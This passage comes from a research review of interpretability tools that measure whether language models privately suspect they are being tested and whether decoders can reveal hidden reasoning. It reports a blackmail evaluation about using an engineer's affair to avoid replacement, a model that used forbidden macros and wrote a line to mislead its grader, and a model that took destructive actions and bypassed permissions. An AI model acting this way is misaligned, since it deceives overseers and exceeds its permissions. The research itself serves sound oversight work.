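This is about 5% when p is 0.1% and 39% when p is 1%. The rates are therefore useful mainly for comparing transcripts that went through the same procedure.

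### Three ways to change what the model should believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure followed the model's belief by making three changes that should make Opus more or less likely to think it was being tested.

The first was to compare evaluations with real use. They collected transcripts from seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. For real use, they took internal sessions with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and random conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. They added conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful requests or attempts to get around its safeguards, because these can look like alignment evaluations.

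Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test. In a sample of real Claude Code use, the grader flagged awareness in two of 50 transcripts, or 4%, which the researchers took as an approximate noise floor. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ from real use.

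Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. The activations probably did represent the idea of a test, but as the topic of the work rather than Opus's view of its own situation. These conversations are a small example of how the measure can produce false positives.

For the second change, the researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector at every layer. The vector was the difference between Opus's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. They set the steering strength to a tenth of the average activation length at the middle layer, which generally kept the text coherent. Steering towards awareness of testing raised the measure and steering away lowered it on all six evaluations they sampled, including capability benchmarks where Opus never mentioned a test.

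Steering towards awareness is an easy test to pass. If the added vector was still present in the activations that the NLA described, a working NLA should mention testing even if the vector had not changed what Opus believed. Steering away is more informative because it starts from what Opus represented without steering. In older transcripts from nine alignment evaluations, six of the evaluations showed almost no measured or spoken awareness before steering. In the other three, both fell steadily as the researchers steered harder. The drop in spoken awareness indicates that the vector affected something Opus used.

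The third change made the evaluations more realistic. Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations as requests a real user might send, while the system prompts stayed the same. For example, one GPQA question gave measurements from an unknown compound and four lettered answers. In the new version, a chemist described a compound they had just made in the lab and asked which of four candidates it was. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, although several differences were within the noise.

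### The test where Opus did speak

The relationship reversed on the blackmail evaluation, where the NLA measure was lower than spoken awareness. This was the only evaluation where spoken awareness exceeded 5%. In it, Opus learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the evaluation checks whether Opus will use the affair as leverage.

Sampling explains part of the shortfall. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the remark about a test took up a small part of them. If the remark occupied 1% of a response, 50 random tokens would all miss it about 61% of the time. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that NLA descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not mention a test, a problem that sampling more tokens would not fix.

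Of the cases in the study, this one comes closest to having a known correct answer, because Opus had stated its suspicion. A decoder that misses a suspicion the model has just stated could also miss an unstated one, so a low reading is weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time, so they recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. They acknowledge that linear probes might serve the same purpose, as might asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They prefer the NLA to a follow-up question because a question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation and depends on an honest answer. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so they think it has less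 opportunity to add its own conclusions.

That advantage may be small, since a decoder can infer that a prompt is a test from its gist alone. Honesty is also not enough, because people who give wrong reasons for their behavior are often sincere, as Šekrst and Geld point out.

### Artificial wording, benchmark format or belief

None of the three changes rules out Šekrst and Geld's objection that a state encoding artificial wording or benchmark format would have moved in the same way. To support construct validity, the study showed that the measure changes when it should, but did much less to show that it stays constant when it should.

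The objection is strongest for the realism edits. Rewriting the chemistry question removed evidence of a test, but it also removed the lettered answers and the impersonal wording, so a measure of formality would have fallen too. The comparison with flagged conversations only partly answers this, since real users who send harmful requests don't usually write in the format of a benchmark. The objection is weaker for steering, because the researchers derived the steering vector from a statement about testing rather than from a difference in style.

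To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the format and the evidence of a test independently. Suppose a system prompt tells the model that support tickets whose digits add up to an even number are drills, while the others come from customers. The model must end its reply to a drill with one phrase and its reply to a customer with another. The same request then arrives as ticket 4172, a drill, or ticket 4173, a real one. Half of the requests look like exam questions and half like ordinary messages. The share of responses with measured awareness might come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

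| | Drill | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Exam format | 40% | 35% |
| Ordinary message | 8% | 3% |

Here the exam format raises the measure by 32 percentage points, while the ticket number raises it by only 5, so the measure depends mostly on format. If it reflected belief, the ticket number would have the larger effect.

The closing phrase also shows when the model has added the digits wrongly and mistaken a customer for a drill. A faithful decoder should then report the model's mistaken belief, while a decoder that inferred the answer from the text would tend to report the correct answer. Researchers would also need to swap the phrases for drills and customers, in case the NLA was only detecting which phrase the model planned to write.

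Even then, the state might be only a label for the ticket. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard requires a belief to combine with other information to determine the model's output. Researchers could test this by steering the state in a new situation, such as one where the model should issue refunds only to real customers, and checking whether its decisions change accordingly. Success would still be better evidence about beliefs that follow from a stated rule than about a suspicion that arises unprompted.

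Šekrst and Geld suggest a less demanding check that researchers could run routinely. They would edit the part of a description that says what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does not, the reconstruction score does not support that part, and they would mark it as unverified. If it does, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior changes as the edited claim predicts. This check would catch many empty claims, but it cannot establish a belief because the edit may work like an added instruction, as in the experiment with rewards for even numbers.

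They also propose reporting the share of false claims about the input text alongside every description, and treating it as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about what the model is thinking. The figure is a useful warning, but the true rate could be lower. On Opus, claims about a text's themes were right far more often than claims about details, and a claim that the model is thinking "this is a test" is closer to a theme.

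### Mathematics without written working

Claims about hidden reasoning are similarly hard to verify, but researchers can partly check them using math problems. If a model has to answer a problem immediately, it must do any intermediate steps inside the network. Researchers can then compare a decoder's description of those steps with the problem and the model's answer.

In June 2026, researchers tried this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, using about 900 competition problems for school students. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, stated the problem five times and required an immediate answer. The NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description, and the researchers took the median grade.

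Gemma answered 15% of all the problems correctly and Llama 18%, so many of their answers may have been guesses. The table therefore covers only the 123 easiest problems. Each model got 45 of these right and 78 wrong.

| Content of the description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
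| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Qwen's descriptions were much worse. One of Gemma's best was about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. More typical descriptions listed several numbers, including the model's answer. Across all the problems Gemma got right, only 6% of the descriptions from before the answer resembled a chain of reasoning.

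The NLA did best where the model's answer was right, which is a reason for caution. That would happen if the NLA were recovering the problem and solving it again. If it were reading the model's working, it should often find the faulty working behind a wrong answer. The pattern isn't conclusive, because models may also do more orderly work on problems they can solve.

### Comparison with an average and with inventions

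The researchers next tested whether the descriptions were precise enough to convey the details of a calculation. For each model, they averaged the last-token activations over a sample of the problems and used the result as the guess for every problem. On Qwen, this constant guess was closer to the real activations than the NLA's reconstructions were, but on Gemma and Llama the NLA did better.

They then varied a single problem, changing the price of a can of soup so that a dollar bought a different number of cans. This time, guessing the average activation gave a lower error than the NLA's reconstructions on all three models. A reconstruction can have a higher error than the average and still carry information. Suppose two activations have the values 1.0 and 1.2 along some direction, and the NLA rebuilds them as 1.5 and 1.7. It has captured the difference between them exactly, but its squared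 error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for always guessing 1.1. Something like this may have happened with Gemma, whose reconstructions did respond to the price. Llama's responded a little and Qwen's apparently not at all. So the NLAs may pick up some details of a calculation, but their reconstruction scores can't be used to show it.

For a second baseline, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problem and ten example NLA descriptions, and had it invent descriptions without seeing the activation. The best of ten invented descriptions reconstructed the activation as well as the real one did. A single invented description usually did worse, and picking the best of ten requires the real activation, so the verbalizer may well have extracted information from the activation that Sonnet could not guess. But a reconstruction score that invented reasoning can match is weak evidence that a description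 of hidden reasoning is correct.

An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B produced neater but less trustworthy accounts. Given the activations from the problem text, it reliably wrote a clear solution that led to the right answer. It did this about as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle had apparently solved the problem itself.

The oracle also produced made-up reasoning when given only later activations. One problem was to find how many teams of at most eight were needed for 128 students, and Qwen correctly answered 16. The oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight to get 4. The graders gave this account the highest mark for coherence, apparently without working through it. Across the whole exercise, the graders' agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.99 on whether a description predicted the answer, 0.71 on coherence and 0.52 on whether the description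 revealed a mistake.

### A mistake that almost any push could fix

One NLA description seemed to explain an error. Gemma had to find the smallest positive integer n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma wrote 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. The researchers edited the description to mention powers of two with composite neighbors instead and steered Gemma with the difference. Gemma then answered 6.

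This is weaker causal evidence than it appears on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake without the description, and when Gemma invented ten descriptions from the problem and the answer, three mentioned Carmichael numbers. The researchers then repeated the experiment on 65 problems whose descriptions seemed suitable for editing. Steering with a problem's own edit corrected Gemma's answer on 11 of them, and steering with the edit from another problem, chosen at random, corrected it on 10. Any moderate steering was often enough to change Gemma's wrong answer to the right one.

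The control is important because the original edit passed the usual test, in which changing the proposed cause produces the predicted answer. A random push would have been unlikely to produce "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment. It could more easily produce the right answer to a mathematics problem, because a model that narrowly chose the wrong answer may already have given the right one almost as high a probability.

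These results may partly reflect the target models. The researchers point out that models of this size may do little interesting reasoning in a single pass, in which case a perfect NLA would have little to report. They trained simple probes to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. Probes at the last layer were right about 80% of the time, but probes at the layer the NLA reads did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. The probes had little training data, so this is only tentative evidence that Gemma had not settled on its answer by that layer. The researchers would like the test to be run on NLAs for the most capable models, whose hidden reasoning would matter more.

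### What Anthropic's system cards claim

For newer models, most available readings come from the developer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. That is probably correct, but anyone who read the script could suspect the same, so the case is weak evidence that the NLA found the motive in the activations.

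Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has a section on measuring unspoken awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, the analysis of activations indicated that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral audit. Counted by turn, the results were:

| Result | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness detected | 83.0% |
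| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| Signs in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Spoken awareness only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Anthropic emphasises the unspoken cases, but the last two rows are a better test of the method because they cover suspicions that anyone could confirm. Leaving aside the unclear turns, the model spoke of a test in 1.1% of turns, and the activations showed clear signs of awareness in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of turns). The method missed most of the confirmable suspicions, much as the NLA did in the blackmail evaluation. The 6.5% could therefore be too low, but it could also be too high if some of those readings reflect artificial prompts.

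Anthropic went further in the June card for Claude Mythos 5, writing that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. This claim about belief needs the same kind of control as claims about testing. A state that responds to dangerous commands would be active whenever the model deletes files, even with the user's permission. If the readings appeared only when the model lacked permission, they would be much better evidence that it knew it was breaking a rule.

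The card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, reports that spoken awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models. Anthropic treats this as a problem for its evaluations, but the increase also gives researchers more cases in which to check whether a decoder finds a suspicion that the model has expressed. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic placed its analyses of activations under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so the readings help determine how much confidence the company has in its behavioral tests.

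*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the most recent figures, which are for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected evaluation awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

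These numbers are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted any sign that the model thought it might be in a test. The newer scale is stricter because it includes a claim that this awareness shaped what the model did. A description that mentions both a test and a decision doesn't show that the model would have decided differently without the suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* (2026) identifies the same gap in NLA descriptions.

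cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior, in either direction or size. If 43% is right, this is the number that matters most, because a model that suspects a test but behaves as it would anyway does little harm to the evaluation. Anthropic could estimate it by suppressing the awareness in the same transcripts, continuing them from the same point, and comparing the model's choices with those it makes after an equally strong push in a random direction.

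## Does the explanation help predict what the model will do?

To learn whether suspicion of a test changed what Mythos 5.2 did, Anthropic would have to find out what the model would have done without that suspicion. Many explanations imply a prediction about what a model would do if the supposed cause were removed. If a misleading variable name caused a model's wrong answer, for example, the model should answer correctly once someone renames the variable. Researchers can check this by running the model again, without knowing anything about its internals.

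### Eagles and penguins

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a score for explanations that language models write. An explanation has high counterfactual simulatability if it helps people predict the model's answers to changed inputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say "yes" about penguins. If it says "no", that answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers.

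Chen and colleagues measure two things. Generality is how varied the questions are to which the explanation implies an answer. Precision is

precision = predictions that match the model's answer / changed questions to which the explanation implies an answer.

If an explanation implies answers to eight questions and the model gives six of those answers, precision is 75%. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached only about 80% precision on yes-or-no questions, and precision did not correlate with how correct and coherent people found the explanations. To check the score, researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

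A reader might predict the answer about penguins just as well without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and counts only the improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two rounds, with people and language models as predictors.

This kind of test doesn't require knowing how the model works internally, because each prediction is checked against the model's answer to the changed input. But it covers only what affects behavior, so two accounts of a mechanism that imply the same answers get the same score, as the thousands of readings of the tiny XOR network would. A true account can also score badly if people can't use it to make predictions. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account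 of the model, but people can't predict its answers from them.

### How CHIVE finds behaviors to explain

Most earlier tests planted a hint in the prompt, because it is hard to find a natural behavior together with an edit that changes it. *Would this change your answer?* automates the search with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), released in August 2026. It has four steps:

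1. The target model writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior in a single response, which stays the same from then on.
3. An Opus agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target writes 30 new responses, and another model applies the yes-or-no question to them.
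4. A separate judge, also Opus, reviews how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma treated max as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses, and claimed that the function returned 2 to 9. The agent then tried these edits, among others:

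| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment added to explain what max and min do | 73% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |

The agent concluded that names suggesting limits had misled Gemma. That is probably right, but CHIVE does not use the written explanation as a label. Unlike the measured rates, the explanation is a language model's interpretation, which could be partly wrong or omit another cause even though the agent ran every experiment correctly.

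CHIVE turns the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. CHIVE discards the claims in between to allow for chance, since a rate near 50% measured from 30 responses has a standard error of about 9 points. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought those edits worth trying. For example, someone might well expect Gemma's error to disappear without the surrounding script. The researchers removed claims that had vague mechanisms, described effects they couldn't reproduce, or involved edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

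### Three tools, no improvement

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation transcript and one claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In the transcript-only baseline, Opus had no other information. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. The table shows the AUROC for Opus and two other predictors.

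| Information for the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and the NLA made Gemini much worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, even when it reasoned in writing before answering. Changing the number of calls allowed, or the number of tokens per call, changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every change was statistically compatible with zero. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool without finding an improvement. The tools also failed to help on the full set of 4,433 original claims, so the filters did not cause the result. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do,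 because some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

Opus did take the tools' output into account. The NLA's output changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

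The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but both were already in the transcript Opus had. They stated the link between the two, which Opus needed, for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by just 0.001. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a similar problem. When an oracle correctly identified why a model had changed course in its reasoning, an experiment with edited text suggested that the oracle was mostly repeating nearby keywords.

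Two cases from earlier runs show how the NLA could help or mislead. In one, a user pasted code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly explained one expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The NLA's descriptions repeated this idea without mentioning where the code came from, and Opus correctly inferred that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the expression alone. In the other case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals but had no channel name, so it copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because xqc is a well-known streamer, the descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. Opus concluded that changing the default would not matter, but the change eliminated the behavior.

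Similar tools had helped in audits of models with planted secrets, where a secret word could stand out because it appeared nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so its presence in the activations doesn't distinguish it from everything else in them.

Interventions can find links that reading misses. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave models ethical dilemmas and added a suggestion that the person telling the story was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a search of 500 responses found only 113 that acknowledged it. The researchers trained a small network to edit a model's activations so that its next-word predictions matched those it would make with the suggestion removed or added. They used the edits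 to find the positions that mattered most, then patched activations there in the original model. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the wording of the question and through tokens such as spaces and punctuation, which an auditor looking for meaningful words might skip. But poor choice of tokens can't fully explain the CHIVE result, because on short transcripts Opus did no better when it received the NLA's description of every token.

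### What this means for system cards

Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, and *Would this change your answer?* discusses how far the result applies to that use. Most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. A more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations. System cards also often contain claims about a model's beliefs, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Detecting such a belief can be worthwhile whether or not it caused anything.

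But this claim is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it thought the bypass was illegitimate, which is a prediction about different circumstances. The researchers conclude that users of these tools should treat causal claims based on their output only as suggestive evidence, and ideally test them by changing the prompt or the activations.

Samuel Marks, one of the paper's four authors, goes further in defending the tools in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. Marks calls CHIVE a fair test and counts the result against the tools, but expects them to be most useful where editing the prompt can't settle the question. One such case is whether a model held back from serious harm only because it recognised a test. This is hard to check by experiment because it is hard to build a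 realistic test in which a model could kill somebody. Another case is an answer with deliberate flaws too subtle for people to notice. By contrast, every behavior in CHIVE depends on something an investigator could edit.

Even so, Marks thought the tools could have helped with some of CHIVE's cases. In one, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 for a story, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its written reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from first to last in the list, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. An interpretability tool might have shown that the show's position was salient to the model.

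Marks may be right about where the tools could help most, but the tools have a mixed record in cases researchers can check. Besides the CHIVE result, the NLA missed suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 had just stated.

The researchers also recommend that audits separate what only the tool reveals from what a reader can learn from the transcript. Most case studies in system cards lack this comparison. An auditor could make it by having someone write down their conclusions from the transcript before anyone consults the tool.

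The comparison could change how impressive a finding looks. Anthropic credits NLAs with helping find the training data that made Opus 4.6 reply in other languages. *Would this change your answer?* tests whether older Claude models could guess that cause from a description of the behavior alone. Opus 4.1 included it among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did in six. For each of the other three case studies in the NLA paper, both models did so in at least eight of ten attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have hinted at them. But if a capable model can usually guess the cause, the tool has to help auditors choose between plausible guesses, which is what CHIVE tests.

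### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on roughly 40,000 claims each. In every example, they showed the model one of its own transcripts and asked whether a certain edit would change its behavior. The researchers then tested the models on planted hints, which had not appeared in training. Some hints gave the user's opinion on a moral dilemma, while others suggested an answer to an exam question, for instance by attributing it to a Stanford professor. The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

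| Predictor | Opinion: influence detected | Opinion: false alarms | Exam: influence detected | Exam: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, reading the transcript | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |

The untrained model said "yes" to almost everything, so its detection rate is uninformative. Training made its answers informative, especially about opinions. The larger model also improved but still rarely said "yes". It detected only 11% of the influential opinions and 45% of the influential exam hints, with almost no false alarms. On new CHIVE claims, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus.

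Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The researchers tested whether the trained models used privileged information by training Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the reverse experiment gave the same result. Qwen had probably learned regularities in its own behavior that another model could learn equally well from examples.

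*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a later paper, reports more success with a different design. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, an observer that answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The two roles share the same weights, and the observer can use the activations the assistant computed while it wrote. In the first stage of training, the observer predicted features of coming replies and answered questions about replies shaped by instructions it couldn't see. The second stage taught it to reason before answering, partly on CHIVE questions. If the observer predicted that a behavior would occur with probability p and it occurred at a rate y, the reward was

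1 − (p − y)².

A prediction of 70% for a behavior that occurs 20% of the time earns 0.75.

This observer is the trained copy of Qwen that did worse than an activation oracle at predicting replies before they were written. It did better on five tests of finished replies, which covered flattery, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims about being human or having run code, and estimates swayed by irrelevant values. The table gives the average AUROC when each method answered without reasoning first.

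| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Qwen trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Qwen, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer improved most on the tests of flattery and swayed estimates, both of which required it to predict what the model would have done in other circumstances. One question was whether Qwen's estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes would shift if a high estimate meant a donation to a bad cause. When the observer reasoned first, the second stage of training raised its average from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822.

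The researchers take the low scores of the two larger models as evidence that the observer benefits from access to the assistant's internals. This conclusion conflicts with CHIVE's comparison of Qwen and Llama, and the new evidence for it is ambiguous. Both larger models scored far below GLM-5.3, which had no special training, so something besides a lack of access may have lowered their scores. An outside model that had learned the task well would make a fairer comparison.

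Even perfect predictions from the observer would not explain how the assistant works. The observer might correctly predict that renaming two parameters will fix an error without identifying which components respond to the names. Its training rewards correct statements about behavior, which it could learn to make without describing any internal state. The researchers raise this possibility and suggest manipulating internal states directly. If they changed a state but kept the text the same, and the observer's answer changed to match, that would be evidence that the observer can report on the state.

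Sharing weights is also risky because training that gives the assistant a bad goal might affect the observer too. The researchers have not yet tested the observer on models with planted goals, where they would know what an honest answer should contain.
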